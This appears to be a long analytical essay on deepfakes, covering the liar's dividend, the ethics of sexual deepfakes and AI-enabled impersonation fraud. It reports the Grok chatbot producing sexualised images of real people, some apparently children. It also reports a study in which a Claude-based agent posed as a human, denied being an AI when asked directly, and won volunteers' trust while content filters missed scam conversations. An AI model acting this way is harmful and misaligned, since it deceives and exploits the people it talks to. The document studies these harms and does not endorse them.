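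She also points to how long it used to take to fake a video. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed him doing it. The videos were convincing partly because nobody could have faked them so quickly. Now that a convincing fake takes little time or money to make, a second video adds much less evidence unless it comes from someone unconnected with the source of the first.

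Relying on witnesses to check one another also has a drawback. Rini notes that recordings have helped people whose word others tend to discount, as when bystanders filmed police brutality against Black Americans. Such people would lose most if disputes again depended on whose word is trusted more.

Habgood-Coote seems right that viewers have always had to trust somebody, but a backstop only has to be independent of the people whose statements it checks. A doctor can use a thermometer to test a patient's claim to have a fever without inspecting the factory, because the manufacturer has no stake in the answer. Nixon's tape was powerful evidence because it came from his own machine and did not depend on his accusers' honesty. Deepfakes threaten this limited independence much more when a party to the dispute supplies the clip than when several strangers do.

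Rini and Habgood-Coote disagree partly about facts. In 2023 Habgood-Coote, like Atencia-Linares and Artiga, thought that convincing deepfakes were hard to make, and cited crude fakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin from the year before. Rini correctly expected the technology to improve greatly within five or ten years. She also warned in 2020 that within a few years people might have little reason to trust what strangers tell them. Convincing fakes are now easy to make, but so far there is little sign of such a collapse in trust. Rini thinks recordings made people more truthful, while Habgood-Coote thinks there was never a golden age of reliable recordings. Neither has data on how often people lied before and after cameras became common.

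### Cavedon-Taylor's catch-22

Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, thinks that Rini and other pessimists have misjudged the danger to politics, and that the real danger may be worse. He found no evidence that deepfakes had seriously disrupted an election, although sexual deepfakes had already harmed many women. He does not think poor quality explains the difference, because as early as 2019 a cloned voice was good enough to trick an employee of a British energy company into sending $243,000 to fraudsters. He thinks voters already hear so much spin and lying that they are skeptical of political information, so a forged video has little effect on them and forgers have little reason to make one.

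Suppose a country then cleaned up its politics with effective fact-checking and penalties for lying. Voters would gradually come to believe more of what they heard, which would give forgers a more trusting audience. The catch-22 is that deepfakes are therefore a reason against the reform, but without it the lying continues. Cavedon-Taylor calls the reason "pro tanto", meaning that other considerations may outweigh it.

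He considers five objections. One is that his argument is just ordinary pessimism. He replies that the harm depends on how truthful a country's politics already is, and that it comes from discouraging reform as well as from swinging votes. Another is that any serious reform would also deal with deepfakes. He answers that these are separate tasks, because politicians owe voters honesty and an anonymous forger abroad owes them nothing. He does not expect honest politicians to solve the problem by denouncing fakes either. They have no duty to correct every falsehood about a rival, and sensible voters would still want to investigate an incriminating video of a politician they trusted. He accepts that identifying and labelling deepfakes might work in principle, but a video that voters know to be fake can still leave them associating a candidate with a disgusting act.

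The most damaging objection is that Cavedon-Taylor has no evidence that more honest politicians would make voters more credulous about video. He replies that he is describing a plausible possibility, not making a prediction, but this is a weak defence. People can trust politicians more without trusting anonymous clips more, and voters who care about evidence might look harder at where a clip came from. Even if voters did become somewhat more credulous, forgers would have to exploit this to do a great deal of harm to cancel the benefit of politicians lying less.

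Cavedon-Taylor also argues that deepfakes would still do harm if they became so common that nobody believed any video. Many voters know their leaders only through recordings, which they use to hold politicians to what they have said and promised. If voters stopped believing recordings, they would find it harder to hold politicians to account.

### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. They expected this advantage to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, so campaigns to warn people could make the excuse more believable.

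The liar's dividend goes to the person whom a recording incriminates, whereas general distrust of recordings is an attitude among the audience that can do damage even when nobody is lying to escape blame. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents called it a deepfake, and Rini notes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup against him, although the video was probably genuine. The dividend may not require much general distrust, because loyal supporters who trust most videos may still welcome an excuse to ignore an incriminating one.

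*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives two examples of the tactic from 2017. An American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts confirmed they were real. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". Both men said this before deepfakes came to wide public attention that December, so the tactic does not depend on the technology, but deepfakes may make it more convincing.

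### Testing whether the excuse works

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Of the participants, 11,820 read about it and 3,467 watched a video. The researchers made the text versions from transcripts of the videos, so the words were the same in both.

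In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation. The claim had two versions. In one, the politician played on uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more. In the other, the politician tried to rally supporters by blaming opponents. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

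Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with saying nothing, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

| Experiment | Text, uncertainty | Text, rallying | Video, uncertainty | Video, rallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 | no clear effect | 0.14 |

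Both claims worked against a written report. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the incident and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either claim. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable. The claims usually failed against video. The one exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when Schiff and colleagues suggest partisan feeling may have been strong. People had also become more aware of deepfakes. The share who had never heard of them fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the later one, though the two samples came from different survey companies.

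The claims may work partly by changing what people believe. In one text experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Among participants who saw no response from the politician, 44% believed the words were real, compared with 36% of those who saw the uncertainty claim and 35% of those who saw the rallying claim. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question had found no clear change. None of the four experiments found that the claims lowered trust in the media, so a politician can benefit from them without making people more distrustful in general. However, each participant saw only one or two such claims, and Rini's prediction concerns the effect of many.

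It is less clear that the spread of fakes explains much of this gain. In a separate experiment, 2,996 people all read the story as text. The uncertainty claim won 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference small enough to be chance. Much of the benefit may come simply from denying the scandal, which politicians did long before anyone could blame AI.

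The wording of the denials may also explain part of the gap between text and video. The politician only had to say that a text report was false, but for the video had to say that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a more specific and perhaps less plausible accusation.

### Whether video still resists denial

The experiments ended in November 2022, before text-to-video models could produce convincing scenes. Viewers now have better reasons to doubt what they see.

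Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested false denials of video evidence again. Participants in an online experiment saw video of one of two potentially scandalous political incidents, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who saw the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability higher than those who saw the apology. This weakens the case that video is safe from denial, but it does not contradict the earlier result, because Schiff and colleagues compared claims about video with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology, which admits the offence. Even viewers who believe the video might see a politician who refuses to apologise as a stronger leader. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with silence to tell whether video has become easier to deny since 2022.

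Real cases since then are hard to interpret. The online encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*, citing *The New York Times*, mentions a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that people mistook for a fake during the 2026 Iran war, when AI-generated videos of the war were circulating widely. This case is closer to the Gabon case than to Nixon's, since the mistake did not help Netanyahu escape blame for anything on the recording.

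*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines online reactions to a deepfake. In March 2024 a news presenter posted a recording in which the Sudanese general Abdel Fattah al-Burhan seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators later found it was AI-generated. Most commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. People mainly judged the recording by its source and by whether it fitted their politics, and some believed it while rejecting the presenter's account of it. The commenters treated the recording as one more partisan statement, much as Rini feared. But they may have treated recordings that way before deepfakes, and people who comment on a political post are probably more partisan than most.

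A denial can also help the person making it without convincing anyone that a recording is fake. In international criminal trials, a claim of fakery can have procedural value even if the judges reject it, according to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026). A politician's denial may be easier to counter. In one of the text experiments by Schiff and colleagues, the politician's gain from the uncertainty claim disappeared among participants who then saw a fact-check rejecting it. But the gain was small to begin with, at 0.08 standard deviations, and the fact-check came immediately. Outside a survey, a correction may arrive days later and reach fewer people than the denial did.

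## The wrong done to the person depicted

A fact-check can correct a false belief about a politician, but it does much less for a woman whose face somebody has put into a sexual video, because many viewers already know the video is fake. Most early deepfakes were of this kind. Benn's *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* cites a 2019 study by the security company Deeptrace, which found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those used women's faces. Papers still quote the figure in 2026, but it predates text-to-video models and is a poor guide to the proportion today.

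The best recent figures concern children. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that, over the previous year, somebody had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes. In some of those countries, one child in 25 was a victim. In a survey published in 2025 by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, about 6% of teenagers said somebody had made such an image of them, and one in eight knew a victim. These surveys probably miss some victims who don't know the images exist. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. That count depends partly on where its analysts looked, but a change of this size surely reflects a real increase.

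Nudification tools have made the abuse much easier, because they need only one photograph, which a classmate can take from social media.

### The Grok episode

At the end of December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's picture and tell Grok to put her in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

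The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced there in that period. The group counted revealing clothing as well as nudity. It did not check the prompts, so the total may include pictures of people who had consented or who do not exist. AI Forensics, a European research organisation, looked at about 20,000 images from the week after Christmas. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

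On 9 January X limited Grok's image features on its network to paying subscribers. Five days later it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised pictures of one another, even after telling it that the person pictured had not consented.

These pictures can't have deceived many people, since the instruction appeared directly above the result. In *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, Mahr (2026) points to a growing body of research that finds the main harm of sexual deepfakes comes from creating and circulating them without consent, not from deceiving viewers. Philosophers agree that doing this without consent is usually wrong but disagree about why.

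### Private images and private fantasies

The philosopher Carl Öhman imagines that B makes a pornographic deepfake from pictures that A has put online. Only B can ever see the video, and A can never find out about it. Öhman thinks most people would still say that B does something wrong. But most people also accept ordinary sexual fantasies, and Öhman can find no obvious moral difference between the two, since in both cases B reworks public pictures of A for private use. Öhman calls this the "pervert's dilemma".

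One reply is that a deepfake, unlike a fantasy, is a file. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, point out that people can share a file on purpose or by accident, and hackers can steal it. This is a good reason for lawmakers to treat the two differently, but it doesn't solve the puzzle, because Öhman stipulates that the video can never leak.

Öhman argues that B's video, taken alone, is no worse than a fantasy, but that deepfake pornography as a practice helps to reduce women to sexual objects, even though no single video makes the difference. People condemn B because they cannot help thinking of the wider practice. This would explain why a pornographic fake of an actress seems worse than one of a powerful male politician.

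In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) accepts that most deepfake pornography contributes to the oppression of women, but doubts that this fully explains the wrong. If B had made the video of a rich, white, heterosexual man, most people would presumably still think B had wronged him. Benn adds that harm to women as a group does not explain the complaint of the particular woman whose face B used.

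All this assumes that B has done something wrong. Öhman admits having no data on what most people think, and Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will see only a high-tech fantasy. Kirkpatrick therefore offers a theory for people who already share the intuition, and does not claim to convince the others.

### Consent to being shown

De Ruiter (2021) argues that the most distinctive wrong is using digital data of people's faces or voices to portray them in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed, because people's image and voice are closely tied to their identity. Whether a deepfake is wrong also depends on whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended, so deepfakes are not inherently wrong. This account fits the Grok pictures well. But people are unwilling to be portrayed in many ways, and a vain politician's objection to an unflattering joke seems to carry less weight.

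Benn's narrower account concerns sexual images. It starts with a couple secretly filmed having sex in a rented flat. They consented to the sex but not to the recording, so the wrong must lie in making the image. Making a sexual image of someone therefore requires consent separate from any consent to the act it shows. So a deepfake can wrong the person depicted even though no sexual act took place. Children cannot give this consent, so a sexual deepfake of a child always wrongs the child.

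According to Benn, an image can be "of" a person because it looks like them or because it has a material connection to them, as a photograph does because light from their body produced it. A blurred photograph of someone's feet is still a photograph of that person, even if nobody could recognise them. Benn argues that editing does not remove this connection. Victorian studios routinely slimmed their customers' waists, and a phone can apply a filter before it takes the picture, so there is no sharp line between a photograph and a doctored image. The connection has limits, however, and if an artist takes the colour of a single pixel from someone's photograph, that person probably has no claim over the result.

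Benn uses a definition from the philosopher Michael Rea to explain how an innocent photograph can become pornography. An image is pornography if we can reasonably expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. Rea's example is a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe that would count as pornography in *Hustler* but did not in *Life*. On this definition, a picture of a woman in a bikini can be pornography if strangers ordered it for their gratification. The definition fits less well where users wanted to humiliate a woman and had no sexual interest in her. Her complaint seems just as strong then, which suggests that other things matter besides how the audience uses the picture.

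Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that lack of consent cannot fully explain what is wrong with deepfake pornography. A fake video of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, eating an apple would also lack her consent, but few people would think it as bad as the pornographic deepfakes of her over which she sought €100,000 in damages. Räsänen concludes that something about sex must make the difference, and argues that people who think sex is special in this way cannot easily accept paid sexual content on sites such as OnlyFans, which treat sex as an ordinary job.

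The first half of the argument is right, and it shows that Benn needs to say more about why sexual images create a special need for consent. The second half is weaker, because something can be so important that taking it without permission is a grave wrong, while giving it away is acceptable. Stealing a kidney is far worse than stealing an apple, but it doesn't follow that donating one is wrong. Räsänen considers a similar reply, that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds of autonomy, and objects that this makes sex special again. But the reply only makes control over sex special, and someone who chooses to sell sexual pictures is exercising that control.

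### Power over someone's likeness

In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) describe sexual deepfakes as "virtual domination". Users of the early Reddit forum casually requested particular actresses in particular sex acts. They wanted a specific woman, but only as a body they could control. Rini and Cohen predicted that better software would let users go beyond swapping faces and pose a whole simulated person. Grok's users could do something close to this by typing a reply, often where the woman could see it.

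Domination explains why the Grok pictures were so offensive even when they showed less skin than an ordinary beach photograph. It less clearly explains Öhman's private case, because B has complete power over a picture but none over A, whose life goes on unchanged.

Kirkpatrick tries to explain how B can wrong A without affecting her life. A trespasser who walks through a house and leaves everything as it was does no damage but still wrongs the owner, because the owner gets to decide who comes in. Kirkpatrick, following the philosopher David Owens, calls this an authority interest, meaning an interest in having the power to permit or forbid something, whatever the consequences. People have such an interest in who may use their face and voice to generate new performances, and B violates it even if nobody ever sees the video.

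Another thought experiment separates this idea from worries about false impressions. A pornographic actor has performed a scene that is already public. Somebody films a double repeating it frame by frame, then puts the actor's face on the double. The fake shows nothing untrue or private about the actor, yet Kirkpatrick thinks it wrongs them. The comparison is with a creditor who is owed £50, steals the debtor's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly that sum, even though only the debtor had the right to sign it.

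A chatbot or avatar modelled on a real person raises a further problem. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* observes that because a simulation can respond, it gives its user a kind of relationship with someone who has had no chance to negotiate or refuse it.

### Speech and memory

A fake can wrong its victim by pressuring them to respond. Rini and Cohen retell a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that an opponent has sex with pigs. An aide objects that nobody will believe it, and Johnson replies that he just wants to make the man deny it. A deepfake could put much more pressure on a victim to respond than a rumour does. Rini and Cohen call the result "illocutionary harm", from the philosophers' term for what people do by speaking, such as promising or denying. They argue that it wrongs people as speakers, even if everyone believes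 the denial.

A fake can force someone to address a subject publicly even when its content is true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. She did not want to deny being a lesbian or to talk about it, and for several years she managed to avoid the subject with reporters. Rini and Cohen argue that a deepfake of her announcing it would have forced her to confirm or deny the claim.

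Roberts (2023), in *How to do things with deepfakes*, considers "open" deepfakes, which appear to address a command, plea or invitation to someone outside the recording. In a crude 2022 fake, for example, Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to order Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Most discussions concern "closed" deepfakes, which work as false records of an event, like a video of two politicians plotting. An open deepfake succeeds if its audience obeys, so counting only the false beliefs it creates misses much of the damage.

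Roberts thinks these fakes are especially cruel when they exploit love. A parent who hears a child's cry for help acts on trust built over years. Someone who fakes that cry exploits the relationship, and Roberts considers this worse than gaining the same advantage by impersonating an anonymous official. The child is wronged as well as the parent, because the faker has used the child's voice against someone who loves them.

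Rini and Cohen's most speculative worry is "panoptic gaslighting", in which an abuser slightly alters many recordings of a victim's life until the victim no longer trusts their own memory. There is some evidence that doctored recordings can change what people remember. In one experiment, people who saw fake video of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. But the experiments concern single, fairly minor events, and do not show that anyone could undermine a person's memory in general. A victim who knows about deepfakes could also suspect the recordings rather than their own memory.

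### Hard cases

The table applies four of the accounts to the same six cases. Some of the verdicts are inferences, since none of these philosophers discusses every case.

| Case | de Ruiter | Benn | Rini and Cohen | Kirkpatrick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake that nobody else sees | Wrong if the person would object, though this is disputed | Wrong | Perhaps domination, but no forced speech | Wrong |
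| Sexual deepfake shared with a label | Wrong if the person would object | Wrong | Domination, and perhaps forced speech | Wrong |
| Sexual drawing of a real person | Probably outside the account | Probably wrong if recognisable | Unclear | Apparently permissible |
| Satirical deepfake of a politician | Depends on objection, deception and intent | Unclear, because it is not sexual | Wrong if it forces a reply | Wrong without permission |
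| Sexual deepfake of a dead person | Wrong if the person would have objected | Relatives cannot consent for the dead | Domination, but no forced speech | Unclear who could give permission |
| Performer's body under another face | Depends on whether either would object | Both must consent | Objectifies both | Both must consent |

People who agree that sharing a deepfake is wrong disagree about whether it is wrong to make one and keep it private. Kirkpatrick reads de Ruiter's argument as an objection to spreading deepfakes, since a picture no one else sees cannot change how others see the person depicted. The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins likewise think that sharing a sexual deepfake violates the depicted person's right not to have others tamper with their social identity, but that making one and keeping it private may not be inherently wrong.

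Labelling a deepfake as fake makes little difference to the objections based on consent, domination or authority, since none of them depends on what viewers believe. It makes much more difference to Roberts's objection, because a parent who knows that the cry for help is fake will not act on it. Labelling would also prevent most gaslighting.

A sexual drawing of a real woman is the hardest case for Kirkpatrick, who argues that a painter interprets a person through skill and labour, whereas deep-learning software uses the person's own features as raw material. Kirkpatrick's example is an ordinary oil painting of a celebrity, but the same reasoning seems to permit a sexual drawing, even one as lifelike as a photograph. The woman depicted would have much the same complaint as if software had made it. Kirkpatrick also applies the theory to genuine intimate photographs shared without permission,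 which need not involve an algorithm, so the use of deep learning can hardly be what matters most. Öhman would permit the drawing because men do not commonly use such drawings to oppress women, though this could change. Benn would require the woman's consent, as for any sexual use of a recognisable likeness, and this is the more plausible verdict.

Satire poses a similar problem for Kirkpatrick's theory. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a deepfake of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. At the end he seemed to say that climate change was fake, "just like this video", though some commenters missed the joke. Kirkpatrick allows an animator to make a crude caricature of a politician without asking, but the theory implies that a deepfake making the same joke wrongs him, even if it is labelled as fake. The comparison with the forged cheque seems to fail here.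 A signature matters because it commits the person who signs, and a video that announces itself as fake commits Trump to nothing. On Kirkpatrick's view, other considerations, such as the value of mocking the powerful, could outweigh the wrong, but it is doubtful that the video wrongs Trump at all.

When the person depicted is dead, it is unclear who can give permission. A 2021 documentary used an AI-generated voice to read aloud an email that the late chef Anthony Bourdain had written but never spoken. *A Privacy Torts Solution to Postmortem Deepfakes* (2023) recounts that the director claimed to have the approval of Bourdain's loved ones, and that Bourdain's ex-wife publicly denied giving hers. The words were Bourdain's own, so the objection cannot be that the film misquoted him. Kirkpatrick allows film-makers to revive dead actors if they have "the relevant permissions", but does not settle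 who can give them. Benn holds that nobody can consent to a sexual image on another person's behalf, which would prevent heirs from authorising one. Story and Jenkins think the answer depends on how long ago the person died. A fake cannot force the dead to issue a denial or make them doubt their memories, but it could do either to their relatives.

The last case is the pornographic performer whose body appears under someone else's face. Most discussions leave her out, a neglect that Real Life's *Body Doubles* criticises. Her agreement to perform in a scene does not cover this use of it. On Benn's account, the material connection gives her a claim even if no viewer could recognise her. Story and Jenkins instead hold that the video's maker has exploited her work, though the video does not misrepresent her, because she really did perform those acts. If she agrees to the new use, that removes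 her own complaint but not that of the woman whose face is shown.

Newer models can generate the whole scene, so there may be no single performer to ask for consent. Benn notes that if people always remain connected to their photographs, everyone whose pictures were used to train such a model might have grounds to object to any pornography it produces.

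## Impersonation for money

Scammers already use the faked cry for help that Roberts found cruel. In "distress" scams, a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a loved one in trouble. Americans reported losing more than $5 million to these scams in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

Impersonation fraud means getting money, or information that leads to money, by posing as someone else. Some fraudsters pose as a particular person the victim already trusts, such as a daughter, a boss or a sheriff, so the fake has to fit what the victim knows about that person. Others invent someone, such as the attractive stranger in a romance scam. The face and voice then don't have to match a real person's, but winning the victim's trust can take months. Lenders face a similar problem when someone combines real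 and made-up personal details into a "synthetic identity" and borrows money in its name.

### Where models enter a scam

Some of the best evidence on how criminals use generative models comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, many of whom had been trafficked by gangs and forced to take part. In the compounds' "romance-baiting" scams, a worker befriends a stranger by text message and builds trust over weeks or months, and then a senior colleague persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

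Workers start by choosing targets. They send messages in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number, and ask people who reply about their work, family and investments. They drop those who have little money, rarely answer or keep expressing doubts. Some compounds have begun using language models to vary the opening messages.

Models do more of the writing and translating. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 said they used ChatGPT every day. They pasted in victims' messages to get draft replies, had it polish their own drafts, and used it to write in languages they did not speak. When a victim wanted to see who they were talking to, someone with a swapped face appeared briefly on a video call.

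Fraudsters also use fakes to pass identity checks. The FBI describes job applicants who appear to use fake voices in online interviews, where their lip movements or coughs sometimes don't match the sound. They usually want access to the employer's computer network.

### What an attempt costs and earns

A simple formula shows why cheap text and speech matter to a fraudster:

expected profit per attempt = pv − c

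Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, v is the sum taken if it does, and c is the cost of making the attempt. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each success brings in $500. The average attempt then brings in 50 cents. If it takes $2 worth of someone's time, the fraudster loses $1.50 per attempt. If software cuts the cost to 5 cents, the fraudster makes 45 cents per attempt, or $450,000 from a million of them. The success rate needed to break even falls from one in 250 to one in 10,000, so the scam can become profitable even if the model is no more persuasive than a person.

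Lower costs could also change who the victims are. Compounds turn away poorer targets because a long conversation takes labour. If a model could hold that conversation for almost nothing, a victim with $500 would be worth pursuing. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), 58% of affected households earning less than $80,000 a year called the loss a moderate or severe hardship.

So far, labour in the compounds has been too cheap for the gangs to automate their scams on a large scale. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. Nobody reported that a model had taken over the whole scam. The gangs also kept the final stage for their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of preparation. Gressel and colleagues expect falling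 prices and police raids to push the gangs towards automation. That seems likely, but it may not quickly end forced labour in the compounds.

Fraudsters also have to collect the money and hide where it went. If middlemen keep half of each payment, the average attempt in the example earns 25 cents instead of 50, whatever the message cost to write. Cryptocurrency makes this stage easier, and it was involved in $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. But some gangs still send couriers to pick up cash and gold, which a language model does little to help with. This method accounted for about 725 complaints and $312 million in losses that year.

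Victims' growing caution lowers p. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) describes people screening their calls and ignoring messages. If the success rate in the example fell from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, even a 5-cent attempt would make no profit. This caution also hurts honest businesses. One victim told Gallup that she had found the jewellery she wanted for her daughter on another site but was now afraid to buy it.

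### Can a model win a stranger's trust?

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust itself. They asked volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day for a week chatting on WhatsApp with each of two new acquaintances. One was a person and the other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the volunteers did not know this. The agent's software added typing delays and small mistakes, kept summaries of earlier chats and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

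Of the 22 people who finished, 46% complied with the model's request and 18% with the human's. They also reported trusting the model more and sent it most of their messages. Several briefly suspected that it was an AI but accepted its excuses. One asked it directly and believed its claim to be typing between work projects.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) overstates this result by citing it as direct evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and they recommended a different app from the model's. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas most real targets never answer the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. The experiment does show that a model from early 2025 could keep up a friendly false identity for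 a week, which is most of what the compounds' junior workers do.

Safeguards did little to prevent this. When Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human character, none disclosed that it was an AI, even when asked directly. The researchers then ran three content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, and the filters flagged none of them for the right reason. One filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of fake tax scams, which contain threats and demands. The early messages in a romance scam are mostly kind, so a filter that reads one message at a time has nothing to flag.

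### Borrowed faces and voices

The best-known case of impersonating particular people happened at Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. The lawyer Ed Holmes recounts that an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious at first, but a video call with several people who seemed to be colleagues reassured him. According to Fortune (2024), he then made 15 transfers worth $25.6 million. He discovered the fraud about a week after the first contact, when he checked with head office.

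Police said everyone else on the call was fake (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The fraudsters had made the videos in advance from YouTube footage, and the figures on screen did not interact with the employee. A question to the supposed finance chief might have exposed the fraud. With so much money at stake, the fraud made financial sense even if it was unlikely to succeed. If the preparation cost $100,000, which is surely a high estimate, a 1 in 250 chance of success would have been enough to break even on average.

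In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" because nobody broke into the company's systems. An older version of the trick uses a forged email from the boss to order an urgent payment, and the deepfake replaced that email.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people had been using AI-generated voice messages to impersonate senior American officials since April. By December it had traced the activity back to 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) lists officials' relatives and acquaintances among the targets. The impersonators usually sent a text message first and quickly moved the conversation to an encrypted app. Some then asked for a transfer to a foreign bank. Others asked for a copy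 of a passport, a security code or an introduction to someone else, so money was probably not always the aim.

Scammers have since impersonated more local figures. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports one such case, and *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) describes an FBI warning before that year's midterm elections. Some fraudsters target people who have already lost money. *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (SC Media, 2026) describes AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials that send viewers to a fake complaints site, which collects their details for further fraud.

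### How much fraud involves AI

In its report for 2025, the FBI separately counted 22,364 complaints that mention AI, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million. The table compares these losses with all reported losses for some of the main types of fraud.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
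| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

These shares almost certainly understate how often fraudsters use AI. A victim may notice an odd voice but cannot tell that ChatGPT polished a text message. The FBI says that compounds in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, and every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used it daily. Yet complainants connect only 7% of investment losses to AI.

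Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in early 2026, including people who had been scammed but never reported it. About 6% said that someone had tricked them out of money in 2025, which would be 15.1 million people nationally. Gallup multiplied this share by the adult population and by the victims' average loss of $4,371 to estimate a total loss of $68 billion. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few very large losses raise the average (the median loss across all scams described in the survey was $500). Only 13% of the scams had been reported to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency.

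In the same survey, respondents thought AI or a deepfake was involved in 12% of 472 scams, or fewer than 60. The cost of AI fraud can't be estimated as 12% of $68 billion, because scams that use AI may be larger or smaller than the rest.

Companies that sell protection against fraud tend to publish more alarming figures. TechRadar reports an estimate from the security firm F-Secure that 40 million Americans were scammed in a year, nearly three times Gallup's number. But only 52% of the victims in F-Secure's data lost money. If that proportion holds for Americans, about 21 million did, which is much closer to Gallup's number. Gallup's funders also include banks, Meta and Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, but Gallup publishes the survey's questions, sample and margins of error, so readers can check what it measured.

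Growth rates can also mislead. The World Economic Forum (2025) puts the growth in deepfake videos at 900% a year, which would mean a thousandfold increase in three years. But most deepfake videos have nothing to do with fraud, so projecting that rate forward is of little use for estimating losses.

The Consumer Federation of America, a non-profit group, puts the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the estimate seems to rest on the weak assumption that victims report AI scams as often as any others. The summary also describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the total, but the FBI had already counted those complaints under categories such as investment fraud and romance fraud.

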